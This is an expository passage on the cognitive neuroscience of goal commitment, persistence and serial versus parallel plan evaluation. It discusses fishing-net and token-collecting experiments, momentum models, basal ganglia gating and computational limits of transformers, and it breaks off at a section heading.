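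People sometimes do a difficult task first to get it out of the way, which psychologists call precrastination. A rule that always picks the goal with the best ratio of benefit to cost would not predict this. O'Reilly suggests that an unfinished task causes dread, and that people do the harder task first when they clearly can't avoid it. For example, a two-hour tax return might cause 3 units of dread for every hour it waits, and an hour of emails might cause 1. Doing the taxes first would then cause 2 units, because the emails wait two hours. Doing the emails first would cause 3, because the taxes wait one hour. If there were some chance of never having to do the taxes, waiting could be the better choice.

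Because the theory can appeal to either caution or dread, it can explain either order of the tasks after the fact. It makes a real prediction only about avoidability. An experimenter could test that prediction by giving people the same two tasks and telling only some of them that the harder one might be cancelled.

### The fishing-net experiment

Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, measured commitment in a game where staying committed was sometimes a mistake. Players filled a net with crab, octopus or fish. On each turn they saw how much of each kind was on offer and chose one. The net could hold only one kind at a time, so players who switched lost everything already in it. Only a full net earned money. The amounts on offer drifted from turn to turn and occasionally jumped or collapsed.

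Suppose a player's net holds 40 units and already contains 20 units of crab. The crab offer has fallen to 2 units per turn, and the octopus offer is 10. If the offers stay the same, she needs ten more turns to fill the net with crab but only four to start over and fill it with octopus, so she should discard the crab and switch.

Because the offers changed, the researchers compared 30 volunteers with a planning model that was given the rules for those changes. The model simulated many possible futures for each option and chose the option that filled the net soonest on average. It predicted people's choices better than three simpler models, so the volunteers seemed to think ahead. But they all persisted longer than the model did. The researchers measured each person's bias as the number of turns that switching had to save before the person was equally likely to switch or stay. People also became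 more reluctant to switch as the net filled, beyond what the model's choices would explain.

In a separate session, the volunteers did a memory task before each choice. Pictures of the three animals appeared for half a second in random places, and the volunteers then clicked where each had been. They located the animal they were collecting faster and more accurately than the others, even though they knew their answers would not affect the offers. Volunteers with a larger advantage for the current goal tended to persist more in the fishing game (r = 0.50), but with only 30 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.73.

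In their later review, Holton and colleagues describe this as filtering out irrelevant information. The memory results don't quite fit that description, because the longer people pursued a goal, the better they located the animal they were collecting, but they did not get worse at locating the other two.

The correlation doesn't show that attention causes persistence. The current animal might also attract attention because people want it, much as a cue for salt attracts a rat that is short of sodium. The researchers lean towards the explanation that attention was deliberate and goal-directed, because it moved quickly to the new animal after a switch instead of reflecting which animals had earned rewards earlier.

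### Temptation, setbacks and the two phases

A player may have reason to switch because another animal becomes more plentiful, which the researchers call temptation, or because the current one becomes scarce, which they call frustration. These terms describe changes in the offers, not what people felt. As the net filled up, both changes affected choices less, but temptation lost its influence faster.

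As the player made progress toward the animal she had chosen, the offers for other animals mattered less and less, and attention to the chosen animal gradually increased. A strict two-phase model predicts that the other offers would stop mattering as soon as she chose. The results suggest that commitment grows during pursuit, although some of it may still appear at the moment of choice.

The game may make the boundary between the phases look more gradual than it usually is, because it showed every alternative and required a new decision on every turn. A person writing a report, by contrast, can go an hour without thinking about other projects. A defender of O'Reilly's version could also argue that each turn was a separate short goal, with the net as background.

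The results also help to separate two ways of building commitment into a model. One is to add a fixed bonus B to the current goal, so that the agent switches only if:

V(alternative) − V(current) > B

With a bonus, improving the alternative by 1 has exactly the same effect as making the current goal worse by 1. The other way is to multiply the alternative's value by a weight w that shrinks during pursuit:

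wV(alternative) − V(current) > B

Only a shrinking weight makes the pull of other goals fade faster than frustration with the current one. The agent can still abandon a failing goal because it still notices when that goal gets worse.

### The vmPFC and persistence

Brain scans of the volunteers showed that activity in many areas increased as the net filled. Between decisions, activity tracked progress most clearly in the vmPFC. People whose vmPFC tracked progress more strongly before a decision also persisted more (r = 0.46) and had a larger attention advantage for the current goal (r = 0.48). By contrast, the ACC and dlPFC were more active when switching was worth more. In the lower part of the striatum, signals about the alternatives' value faded as the net filled, while signals about the current goal's value remained.

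To find out whether the vmPFC contributes to persistence, Holton and colleagues gave the same game to people with brain damage. Their analysis covers 23 patients, although the abstract gives 26. They looked across the brain for places where damage was associated with less persistence, and only a region of the vmPFC passed their statistical threshold. Five patients had damage there, and in four of them it included the spot that the scans had identified.

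These five patients needed about 0.76 fewer turns to fill a net than patients with damage elsewhere, and they did about as well as healthy people of the same age. They showed no sign of choosing more randomly or using a simpler strategy. The result is striking because brain damage usually makes people worse at a task, but it rests on four or five people and one-sided statistical tests. Most people also persist too much in this game, so the same patients might do worse at a task where tempting alternatives usually turn out badly.

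In O'Reilly's account, the ACC calculates a goal's net value. The scans fit a somewhat different division of roles, in which the vmPFC supports the current goal and the ACC tracks reasons to leave it. Patients with vmPFC damage still switched goals at sensible times, so other areas must be able to supply those reasons.

### Momentum

The planning model in the fishing-net study describes what people should do, and the persistence bias measures how far they depart from it, but neither explains what causes the bias. Players also lost their catch if they switched, so some may have stayed to avoid the loss. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, removed that loss and proposed a mechanism for persistence.

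In their online game, players collected tokens for three suits: cats, hats and cars. Completing a suit, which usually took seven tokens, earned points. Players could switch between suits at any time and keep their tokens for later. One suit was easiest to collect in each block of 30 rounds, and a different suit became easiest in the next block. For example, choosing cats might give a token 80% of the time, and choosing hats or cars only 20%. The game signaled the start of each block but did not show which suit was easiest.

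A player who had nearly finished the cats when they became scarce had to decide whether to persist. Aenugu and O'Doherty compared players with an agent that estimated how soon it could finish each suit. When the agent chose a suit other than the one with the most tokens, players usually went for the one with the most tokens. They also left that suit less often once they had chosen it, and often came back to it after trying another. As a result, they completed fewer suits than the agent.

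The researchers propose that people value a goal by its momentum:

momentum = progress so far × current rate of progress

The name comes from physics, where momentum is mass times velocity. Here progress plays the part of mass. In the example below, the player knows the chances exactly:

| Suit | Tokens | Chance of a token | Average rounds to finish | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 5 of 7 | 20% | 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 | 5/7 × 0.2 ≈ 0.14 |
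| Hats | 1 of 7 | 80% | 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 | 1/7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.11 |
| Cars | 0 of 7 | 20% | 7 ÷ 0.2 = 35 | 0 |

The player would finish the hats sooner, but the cats have more momentum. The cars also show a problem with the formula, because a goal with no progress has no momentum, however good its prospects. The full model therefore adds a separate bias *b* to each goal's value, so that a new goal can still attract the player:

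Q = vm + b

Here *m* is the fraction of the suit completed and *v* is the learned rate of progress. After each round, the model compares the goal's discounted new value with its old value:

δ = γQ(new) − Q(old)

It then adds αδm to *v* and αδ to *b*. This is the prediction error of ordinary RL without an immediate reward.

With α = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, a suit with five of its seven tokens loses only about 6% of its value with each miss, so its value halves after about eleven misses in a row. A player can therefore spend much of a 30-round block on a suit that has become scarce.

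### How well the model fits

Aenugu and O'Doherty compared the momentum model with several rivals. One estimated each suit's prospects but learned them inefficiently. Another combined prospects with past progress. In a third, the persistence model, a simulated player looks for the easiest suit and sticks with it. The momentum model fitted the choices best overall. In the first experiment, it fitted 72% of the 44 players better than the persistence model did. In a version where players were told how much the chances differed in each block, this fell to 58% of 67 players. The other 42%, whom the persistence model fitted better, completed more suits. Some people therefore seem to use a better strategy, at least when they are told how much the chances differ.

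In the early experiments, the inefficient planner and the mixed model also reproduced the main patterns reasonably well. Another experiment therefore used suits of four, six and eight tokens. A player with two of four cats or six of eight cars needs two more tokens to finish either suit, but the cats are 50% complete and the cars 75%. The fitted planner predicted a preference for the short suit, which players did not show, and the momentum model again fitted best. However, the momentum model did not reproduce players' dislike of the middle-sized suit when the differences in chances were small.

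A person who relies on momentum also doesn't have to imagine the future. In simulations where the chances changed gradually, momentum did almost as well as planning, because recent progress was a good guide to what would happen next. It did worse when the chances reversed abruptly. The suits game and the fishing-net game both have abrupt changes, so they may make human persistence look more foolish than it usually is.

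The researchers have extended the idea to goals that contain smaller goals. In *Building agency*, a thesis defended in May 2026, Aenugu (2027) attributes persistence at both levels to momentum, as when someone sticks with a report and also with one chapter of it. Aenugu (2026) scanned 29 people during a task with both levels of goal in *Goals and subgoals are dissociably represented in hierarchically organized behavior*. Momentum for the larger goal appeared in medial frontal, parietal and striatal regions, and momentum for the smaller one at the very front of the brain. Variation in these signals predicted how readily people switched. The regions for the larger goal are broadly consistent with the fishing-net study, though "medial frontal" covers much more than the vmPFC.

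The thesis also proposes a mechanism that could connect momentum with the landscape model. In the circuit Aenugu describes in *Goals as dynamical attractors*, the units for a goal excite one another and inhibit those for rival goals, which keeps the current goal active. A slower signal tracks progress and changes how stable this activity is. In landscape terms, progress would deepen the well, an effect missing from the model of hungry and thirsty mice. Switching tasks would take mental effort because the activity has to be pushed out of the well. So far the support comes from simulations and from networks trained to imitate people playing the game.

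### Are these just sunk costs?

The usual explanation for excessive persistence is the sunk-cost effect, in which people let money, time or effort they can't recover influence what they do next. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory offers a reason for this effect. A loss feels larger than a gain of the same size, so people carry on with a failing project to avoid accepting the loss.

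This could explain some of the persistence in the fishing-net game, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment on choosing before learning the costs, people became committed before they had invested anything. In the suits game, they lost nothing by switching.

Sunk costs and momentum also make different predictions. Suppose two players each have three of seven cats, but one collected them in five rounds and the other in twenty. The sunk-cost effect predicts that the slower player will be more reluctant to abandon the goal because she has invested more, while momentum predicts that the faster player will be, because she has been progressing more quickly. Aenugu and O'Doherty partly tested this by adding a term to all their main models that grew each time a player chose the same suit. Momentum still improved the fit.

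In their review, Holton and colleagues argue that stubbornness can be useful outside the laboratory, for three reasons.

Committing to a goal saves effort. Someone who has decided in the morning to make lasagne can ignore every other recipe and concentrate on the shopping. She also avoids the mental effort of switching between tasks. But avoiding that effort can't fully explain why people stick with a goal, because they readily change their methods. If the local shop has no lasagne sheets, she may drive to another one without considering a different dinner. The review cites an experiment in which people tended to choose goals by habit and then plan how to reach them, which would reserve the effortful thinking for a single goal. Other people may also be relying on the plan, such as a housemate who has agreed to buy the pasta.

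**Protection from temptation.** People's preferences can reverse when a small reward is close. A common model of this is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward of size A that is D hours away is worth A/(1 + kD). Suppose k = 1, a takeaway is worth 5, and a home-cooked lasagne that will be ready an hour later is worth 8. Eight hours before the takeaway is available, it is worth 5/9 ≈ 0.56 and the lasagne 8/10 = 0.8. Once the takeaway is available, it is worth 5 and the lasagne 4. With the exponential discounting of standard RL, the ratio between the two values would stay the same, so the preference wouldn't reverse. Someone who doesn't reconsider when the takeaway becomes available gets the dinner she preferred eight hours earlier. In one study, people who had been reminded of a goal such as studying were slower to recognise words for related temptations, such as "basketball". This is some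 evidence that goals protect against temptation, but the study didn't measure whether people resisted it.

**Motivation when the reward is remote.** The footballer who plays for exercise can't use her future fitness to decide whether to chase a particular ball. Wanting to score gives her something to work towards now. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people start playing a game for one reason, and then the wish to win takes over. This tendency may explain why people get absorbed in play, but it may also lead the footballer to keep playing on an injured ankle, which defeats the purpose of playing for exercise.

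All three reasons predict that people will be stubborn, so finding that they are does not show which reason is right. But if commitment saves effort, people should be most stubborn when there are many alternatives or the alternatives are hard to evaluate. If it protects against temptation, they should be most stubborn when temptation is likely. If goals supply missing motivation, people should hold on more tightly to abstract goals, such as climbing a mountain, than to meals. Holton and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether people adjust their commitment in these ways.

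### How a person gives up

A strict Rubicon model can't easily explain how people abandon goals. If the office worker no longer compares the report with other projects, finding a better project can't make her stop.

One solution is to monitor only the current goal and compare it with a stored standard, such as the expected rate of progress. In models of foraging, for example, an animal leaves a patch of food when the patch yields less than the average for the surroundings, so it doesn't have to inspect every other patch first.

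A simple version can describe the office worker's twenty-minute search for her sales figures. Suppose she expects to complete a tenth of the search every minute. Each minute, the model adds the difference between expected and actual progress to a running total, and she gives up when the total reaches 2. If she finds nothing, she stops after 20 minutes. If she finds half the figures in the first ten minutes and then nothing more, the total is 0.5 after those ten minutes and she continues for another 15. The running total represents frustration, and she can give up without considering what else she could be doing.

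The threshold of 2 is arbitrary here, and a full theory would have to explain what sets it. In O'Reilly's theory, the agent keeps its original estimates of cost and benefit in mind and compares its progress with them. If the goal takes longer or becomes more uncertain than expected, the agent can put in more effort or give up. The textbook links this decision to noradrenaline, a chemical that affects activity across the brain, and to the lateral habenula, a small structure that influences the dopamine neurons. It says that considerable evidence supports a critical role for the habenula but cites no experiment, so this role is best treated as a hypothesis. The scans in the fishing-net study implicate the ACC, although the ACC and the habenula could both contribute to the decision.

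Giving up also has to teach the agent something, or it would soon choose the same hopeless goal again. O'Reilly proposes that dopamine activity dips when the agent abandons a goal and that this lowers its estimate of the goal. The person feels the dip as disappointment. Other feelings could have similar jobs:

| Feeling | What it would signal | What it would lead the agent to do |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | It has reached the goal | Update its estimates and choose another goal |
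| Frustration | Progress is slower than expected | Try harder or give up |
| Disappointment | It has given up the goal | Lower its estimate of that goal |
| Boredom | It has no goal worth pursuing | Look for one |

O'Reilly bases his case for these signals on how universal the feelings are and how closely they follow the course of a goal. He also points to video games, which keep people playing by giving them frequent signs of progress. This evidence makes the proposal plausible but does not test it. Researchers could test it by asking people how frustrated they are during a task like the suits game, then checking whether their answers are a better predictor of when they give up than their rate of progress is.

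Aenugu also separates interrupting a goal from quitting it. The suits game mainly measures interruption, because the tokens remain available, whereas a player who switches in the fishing-net game has to start again. The office worker who goes out for a sandwich stops working because her hunger has become more urgent. Monitoring progress alone can't explain this, since her report is going well. A complete model therefore needs a way for urgent needs to interrupt a committed goal, as well as a rule for quitting.

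### Depression and apathy

Mental illness offers a way to test these models. O'Reilly suggests that in depression, a lack of active goals can lead to disappointment and a low sense of one's own abilities, which makes it harder to take on the next goal. He cites behavioural activation, a treatment that helps people resume ordinary goal-directed activities, and considers it one of the most effective parts of standard therapy. Its success fits his explanation, but the treatment could also work because the activities are pleasant.

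The evidence on whether giving up goals is good for people is mixed. Holton and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which people who found it easier to let go of goals generally reported less stress and better wellbeing. Among people at risk of depression, however, those who let go more easily had more depressive symptoms. The depression may have made them give up, so this doesn't show that giving up was harmful.

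In an experiment on sequences of decisions, people with more apathetic personalities persisted for too long. This is hard to explain if people simply have more or less commitment, since apathetic people should then give up early. Apathy and impulsivity also tend to occur in the same young adults, although they look like opposites. Poor monitoring could explain both findings, because a person who misjudges her progress may abandon a goal that is going well and continue with one that is failing.

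## Flexibility: considering one plan at a time or many at once

When the office worker finds the kitchen tap dry, she keeps the goal of getting a drink and looks for another way to reach it. She may never have faced this problem before, but she thinks of something within seconds. O'Reilly's second question was how a motivational system can adapt so quickly. He answers that people consider complex plans one at a time, which is slow but lets them apply everything they know to each plan.

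O'Reilly's argument has five steps:

1. A body can generally do only one thing at a time, and thinking seems to have a similar limit. People who appear to be multitasking are usually switching rapidly between tasks.
2. A goal is spread over several brain areas, which represent its outcome, its plan and its net worth.
3. If these areas represented several plans at once, they could lose track of which cost belonged to which plan.
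4. The brain therefore evaluates one plan at a time, so that whatever is active in the other areas applies to that plan.
5. Because the plans take turns, the same circuits can evaluate all of them, including plans for unfamiliar problems.

Suppose the office worker is considering both climbing to a fountain on the third floor and asking a colleague next door for water, and her ACC signals "effortful". If her dlPFC represents both plans, the signal doesn't indicate which one is effortful. Psychologists call this a binding problem, and it doesn't arise if only one plan is active.

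The system is flexible because it considers plans one at a time and can reuse the same process for each. The same way of estimating distance works for a fountain, a shop across the road or a café in a city the person has never visited. A brain that evaluated all three together would need to make three estimates at once and keep them separate. O'Reilly adds that the conclusions of one step can stay active and inform the next.

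Being able to act on only one plan at a time does not mean that people can consider only one at a time. A person can walk through only one door, but she might compare two at once before choosing. The argument for considering plans one at a time therefore depends mainly on the risk of confusion.

### Go, NoGo and the next candidate

Herd, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making*, turned the idea into a neural network. O'Reilly was one of the authors. The network makes a decision in repeated rounds:

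1. One part of the cortex, the proposer, settles on a single plan that suits the situation and the goal. It does this quickly, by constraint satisfaction.
2. Other cortical areas, the predictor, work out what the plan would lead to. This step takes extra time, and Herd and colleagues think that people sometimes skip it.
3. The basal ganglia accept or reject the plan. Go neurons favour it and NoGo neurons oppose it, with strengths that depend on how similar predictions turned out in the past.
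4. After a Go, the frontal cortex holds the plan and acts on it. After a NoGo, the units for the rejected plan become less active, so a different plan can win the next round.

When the outcome arrives, the dopamine prediction error trains both the proposer and the basal ganglia.

With some invented numbers, the office worker's choice could go like this. She accepts a plan if Go exceeds NoGo by more than 0.1.

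| Candidate | Prediction | Go | NoGo | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tap | No water | 0.1 | 0.8 | NoGo |
| Third-floor fountain | Water, after three flights of stairs | 0.4 | 0.5 | NoGo |
| Colleague's jug | Water, after a short walk and a polite request | 0.8 | 0.2 | Go |

She considers the tap first because it has worked on most afternoons. She settles on the jug and never considers the water cooler in the lobby, which might have been even better. The procedure finds an acceptable plan, but not necessarily the best one, and the result can depend on the order in which plans come to mind. Herd and colleagues also discuss monkey recordings by Hunt and colleagues (2018), which suggest that the brain works more carefully, comparing each option with the best one so far.

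### What the model learned

Herd and colleagues tested the network on an abstract task with ten situations, five plans and four goals. In each situation, each plan led to a particular result, which supplied one outcome, such as food or water. The network earned a reward if the outcome matched its current goal. It could consider up to five plans before time ran out.

There were 40 pairs of situation and goal. The network trained on 36 of them, and the researchers then tested it on the other four with learning switched off. They ran each version 50 times and compared several ways of making the decision:

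| Version | Correct on trained pairs | Correct on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 95.9% | 47.7% |
| Plans come up at random | 95.8% | 92.0% |
| Predicts only how good a plan is | 92.9% | 25.9% |
| Predicts result and outcome without separate steps | 89.0% | 20.6% |
| Makes no prediction | 69.9% | 21.1% |

Choosing at random gave about 32%. The version without predictions reached 69.9% only after the researchers added a punishment for failure.

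Predicting in two steps explains the 92%. While looking for water, the network can learn that plan 3 in situation 2 leads to result 7. While looking for food somewhere else, it can learn that result 7 supplies food. The first time it needs food in situation 2, it combines these facts to predict that plan 3 will supply it. A network that has learned only how good plan 3 was for getting water can't do this.

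The full model did much worse on new pairs because its basal ganglia had learned to accept almost any plan the proposer suggested. They had learned this because, by late in training, the proposer's first plan was correct 74% of the time. On new pairs the first plan was correct only 22% of the time, but the basal ganglia often accepted it anyway. Practice had made the model faster but less flexible, and Herd and colleagues offer this mechanism as an explanation of how habits form.

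The experiment provides much less support for considering plans one at a time. All five versions did this, so comparing them cannot show that it helps. The improvement came from dividing the prediction into steps, which the designers had built in. The new pairs also contained only familiar situations and goals.

### Can the brain keep two values apart?

Recordings from monkeys show that the brain has another way of avoiding confusion. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023) analysed 929 neurons in five areas that respond to reward, including the OFC and vmPFC. Six monkeys saw two gambles a second apart, one on each side of a screen, and then chose between them.

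A group of neurons can represent both values without mixing them up. Suppose two neurons respond to L, the value of the left gamble, and R, the value of the right one. If both fire at a rate of L + R, values of 8 and 2 produce rates of 10 and 10, and so do values of 2 and 8, so the rest of the brain couldn't use these rates to determine which gamble was better. Now suppose the first neuron fires at L + 0.5R and the second at 0.5L + R. Values of 8 and 2 then produce rates of 9 and 6, while values of 2 and 8 produce 6 and 9.

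All five areas used different patterns for left and right values, and in four of them the patterns partly overlapped. Johnston and colleagues argue that the overlap is a compromise. Completely separate patterns would cause the fewest mix-ups between the two, but what the brain learned about a good offer on the left would not carry over to an offer on the right.

The brain still seems to confuse options sometimes. When monkeys chose the worse gamble, their neural activity looked as though the values of the two gambles had swapped sides. O'Reilly is therefore right that representing several options at once can cause confusion, but this does not show that the brain must consider them one at a time. However, two positions on a screen are an easy case. A separate pattern for every plan a person might consider would soon become unmanageable, and Herd and colleagues accept that learning can solve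 the binding problem for simple, familiar choices.

### Evidence that options take turns

The best evidence that the brain considers options one at a time is Rich and Wallis's finding that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex switches back and forth between the values of two options during a single decision. The value units in Herd and colleagues' model also represent one plan at a time, but only because the researchers built it that way.

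People's eye movements also suggest that they evaluate remembered options roughly in turn. In *The relationship between confidence and gaze-at-nothing oculomotor dynamics during decision-making*, the pictures of the options disappeared for part of the decision, but people's eyes kept moving much as they had when the pictures were there. The paper proposes that people take in the options in parallel and evaluate them one after another, though it notes that only brain recordings could settle this. *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex* argues that sequential evaluation may be the brain's default, because it also seems to occur in abstract decisions where there is nothing to look at.

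The brain may consider less than a whole plan at a time, since the orbitofrontal cortex neurons that Perkins and Rich recorded represented the attribute being attended to rather than the whole option. If so, the basal ganglia could accept or reject a plan only after something else had collected its attributes.

Other researchers interpret OFC activity differently. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, some OFC neurons represent the value of an individual offer, others represent which juice the monkey chooses, and others represent the value of the chosen juice. The same groups of neurons appear whether the monkey sees the offers together or one after the other. On this account, the groups form a circuit that can compare offers without representing them one at a time.

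The recordings also fit O'Reilly's theory less well than they first seem to. Herd and colleagues expect the brain to consider options together when a choice is simple and well practised, and one at a time when it is complex and new. But the monkeys in these experiments had practised simple choices for a long time, so the theory predicts that they would consider options together in the same tasks that provide its best evidence for considering them one at a time. Herd and colleagues say they were somewhat surprised by this result in the 2018 recordings. The brain may consider options one at a time even more often than they thought, or the alternation may reflect how attention works and have little to do with solving new problems.

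### Two reaches at once

The best-known evidence for parallel preparation comes from an experiment by Paul Cisek and John Kalaska. They recorded neural activity in the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps prepare reaching movements. As *Should I stay or should I go?* describes it, a monkey first saw cues for two opposite directions in which it might have to reach. After a delay, another cue showed which was correct. During the delay, the activity represented both directions. After the final cue, activity for the correct direction grew stronger and activity for the other faded.

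Similar results exist for other movements. *Three-dimensional reach trajectories as a probe of real-time decision-making* cites recordings in which a parietal area represented several possible grips at once. *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* describes another experiment, in which monkeys could choose between an eye movement and a reach. One parietal area represented both plans, while a second represented only the chosen one.

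Averaging neural activity over trials can create a false impression of parallel plans. If a monkey prepares a left reach on half the trials and a right reach on the other half, the average will show both. Dekleva and colleagues argued in 2018 that the premotor cortex holds a single plan on each trial, so whether the brain holds several plans at once remains open even for reaching.

Experiments with people can also be interpreted in two ways. In *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions*, volunteers were slower to start a reach, but better at stopping it, when they had to choose between two targets than when there was only one. They may have prepared both reaches at once, with each plan suppressing the other and leaving both weak, so that either was slow to start and easy to cancel. But a person who had not yet settled on either reach would also start late and stop easily.

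Even if the brain prepares movements in parallel, O'Reilly could be right that it considers plans one at a time. A monkey choosing between left and right doesn't have to predict a chain of consequences or compare different kinds of cost. The office worker might consider climbing the stairs and visiting her colleague one at a time, then prepare several ways of grasping the jug at once. This division makes the theory more plausible but also harder to refute, because its supporters can classify any parallel choice as simple. Herd and colleagues accept that behaviour alone would not easily disprove it, and look to recordings of what the brain represents from moment to moment. A decisive experiment would need a problem that is new to the animal.

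### Do the basal ganglia say yes or no?

In Herd and colleagues' model, the cortex supplies a graded estimate of a plan's value and the basal ganglia turn it into a yes or no. Yoshida, Krauzlis and Hikosaka (2026), in *Parallel basal ganglia and frontal cortical outputs differentially encode context-dependent evaluation*, found something closer to the reverse. They recorded from an output structure of the basal ganglia and from an area of the frontal cortex that helps control the eyes while monkeys viewed one offer at a time and accepted or rejected it with an eye movement. Activity in the basal ganglia varied with the offer's rank among those available, while activity in the cortex differed between accepted and rejected offers.

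This concerns eye movements, so the loops that handle goals and plans might work differently. But O'Reilly's own textbook, *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, now also favours the view that the basal ganglia adjust many possible actions by degrees and in parallel, and that areas further along the pathway make the final selection. The brain could still consider plans in turn, but the basal ganglia would not make the decision that ends each turn.

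### What parallel computers cannot speed up

O'Reilly also makes a more general argument from computer science, that many problems cannot be computed in parallel at all because their parts depend on one another, so a brain with universal, flexible abilities must rely on serial processing. As stated, this is wrong, because a parallel computer can do anything a serial one can, if necessary by leaving all but one of its processors idle. The accepted claim is only that some problems seem to gain little speed from extra processors.

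In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use Sudoku to explain the difference between parallel and serial problems. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard one each square depends on the last, so extra people would have to wait. The paper calls a problem parallel if a network of manageable width can solve it in a number of steps that grows very slowly, as a fixed power of the logarithm of the problem's size. For an input of a million items, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20, and its square is about 400. If no such network exists, the problem is inherently serial. Liu and colleagues assume, as most computer scientists do, that some problems solvable in a reasonable time are inherently serial, but nobody had proved it when they wrote.

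Rule 110, one of their examples, also shows that a universal machine need not be serial. It is a row of cells, each on or off. At every step, the cells can all update at once, each according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. With the right starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, though it needs many steps in succession.

The same distinction applies to the office worker. Suppose she has three plans, each of which takes ten steps to think through, and each step depends on the one before. With one set of circuits, she needs 30 steps. With three sets, she could think through the plans side by side in the time of ten steps, but adding more circuits wouldn't make it any faster. Complexity theory therefore gives a reason to think through each plan in steps, but not to consider the plans one at a time, because they can be worked out independently,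 like separate Sudoku puzzles. The reason for considering one plan at a time must be that she would confuse the plans with each other or that she has too few circuits.

### Written steps in language models

Artificial networks face the same limit. Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers, however hard the problem is. Liu and colleagues conclude that a transformer cannot solve inherently serial problems in general in a single pass. If it writes down intermediate results, each one becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the number of steps can grow with the problem. For example, a transformer can find the thousandth row of Rule 110 by writing out one row after another.

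Liu and colleagues prove that diffusion models, which produce an image by refining it many times, can solve only parallel problems, even with more steps, if the network that does the refining has a fixed depth. This matters for theories of the brain because considering plans one at a time is useful as serial computation only if each evaluation builds on the results of the last. In Herd and colleagues' model, little carries over from a rejected plan to the next one except that the rejected plan is temporarily weaker. The network doesn't identify why the plan failed and use that information to generate a better one, as a person might.

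The limits that Liu and colleagues describe apply to the hardest cases of a problem. Many everyday cases have shortcuts, and an approximate answer is often good enough. Liu and colleagues prove that making good choices in some decision problems of the kind RL deals with requires serial computation, but their proof doesn't establish that finding a drink is one of those problems.

### Values that spread from the goal

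A brain could also adapt to a new goal by spreading value backwards from it, as in Zarr and Brown's model GOLSA (Goal-Oriented Learning and Selection of Action), instead of considering plans one at a time. Weighing plans in turn cannot explain how a brain comes up with a good plan to consider. Herd and colleagues' proposer has to learn which plans suit each combination of situation and goal, and its first suggestion for a new combination is usually wrong. In GOLSA, the goal itself guides the agent towards useful actions, as long as the agent already knows which states lead to which.

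Zarr and Brown looked for signs of this process in the brains of 24 people during the treasure hunt with a key and a chest. The study had 96 conditions, which combined four starting places, eight types of trial and three moments within a trial. For every pair of conditions, they measured how different the patterns of activity were in each layer of the model and in each small region of the brain. If a region does the same job as a layer, conditions that produce similar patterns in one should produce similar patterns in the other.

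Patterns in the OFC matched the layers that represent the goal and the values spreading from it. The striatum and the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, matched a layer that represents the next move. The lateral prefrontal cortex matched a layer that stores a sequence of actions. A layer of random noise did not match any region.

The matches were weak, with peak correlations of about 0.03 for the goal and 0.04 for the spreading values, but consistent enough across people to be statistically significant. The goal matched most strongly in the visual cortex, perhaps because people were picturing the place they had to reach. Zarr and Brown did not test a rival model on the same data, and they acknowledge that similar patterns do not prove that the brain performs the same computation.

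GOLSA also isn't entirely parallel. To plan several moves, it simulates the first and then computes the next from the resulting state. It needs a unit for every state, so Zarr and Brown expect that a version for larger problems would have to search one path at a time. Spreading activity may therefore be better suited to finding a route through a familiar building than to solving an open-ended problem.

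### Storing where each action leads

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, gets some of the same flexibility from memory. For each action, the agent stores how often it can expect to reach each place afterwards, with later visits counted for less. If M(a, s) is this expected number of visits to place s after action a, and R(s) is what the place is worth now, the value of the action is:

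Q(a) = Σ M(a, s)R(s)

Suppose the office worker usually reaches the kitchen two steps after turning left and the copy room two steps after turning right. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stored numbers for turning left are 0.9 for the kitchen and 0 for the copy room, and those for turning right are the reverse. If water in the kitchen is worth 10 to her, turning left has a value of 9 and turning right has a value of 0. If she then needs a printout worth 10 instead, the values reverse without her having to learn anything new or imagine either trip.

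Unlike serial weighing, this explains how a person can adjust quickly to a new goal without deliberating. But the stored numbers depend on her past habits. If she has always walked past the door of the meeting room, the number for that room is 0, even though she could easily go in. If someone locks the kitchen, its number stays too high until she learns otherwise. A person who considers a plan and predicts its result can take the locked door into account immediately.

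### Learning through activity

Both methods work best when an agent knows its surroundings. Another theory explains how the prefrontal cortex could adapt to a new task after only a few attempts. Reinforcement learning slowly adjusts a network's connections over many related problems. The trained network can then handle a new problem of the same type without changing its connections, because its ongoing activity stores information about what has happened so far. Similarly, someone who has played many pairs of slot machines may switch machines after only a few losses, because she already knows how such games work and only has to find out which machine is better this time.

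*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* applies this idea to considering options in turn. Its network learned to choose what to evaluate next, using beliefs held in its activity. When the researchers trained it on Rich and Wallis's task, it reproduced the alternation between options seen in the monkeys' OFC. Considering options in turn could therefore be a strategy that a network learns because it works, without a built-in Go or NoGo mechanism. The theory explains rapid learning, whereas Herd and colleagues' model adapts to a changed task only by slowly adjusting its connections. The theory is less useful for problems unlike any the network has practised.

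A person also needs to recognise when the old rules no longer apply. *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex* (Soltani and Koechlin, 2021) proposes that the prefrontal cortex groups what it has learned into task sets, each of which links situations, actions and outcomes. It continually checks how well the current set predicts what happens, and if the predictions become unreliable, it switches to another set or creates a new one. This would let the office worker behave differently in a new job without losing what she knew about the old one. Serial weighing leaves this out, since it assumes she is already using the right knowledge to evaluate each plan.

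### Building a task from old parts

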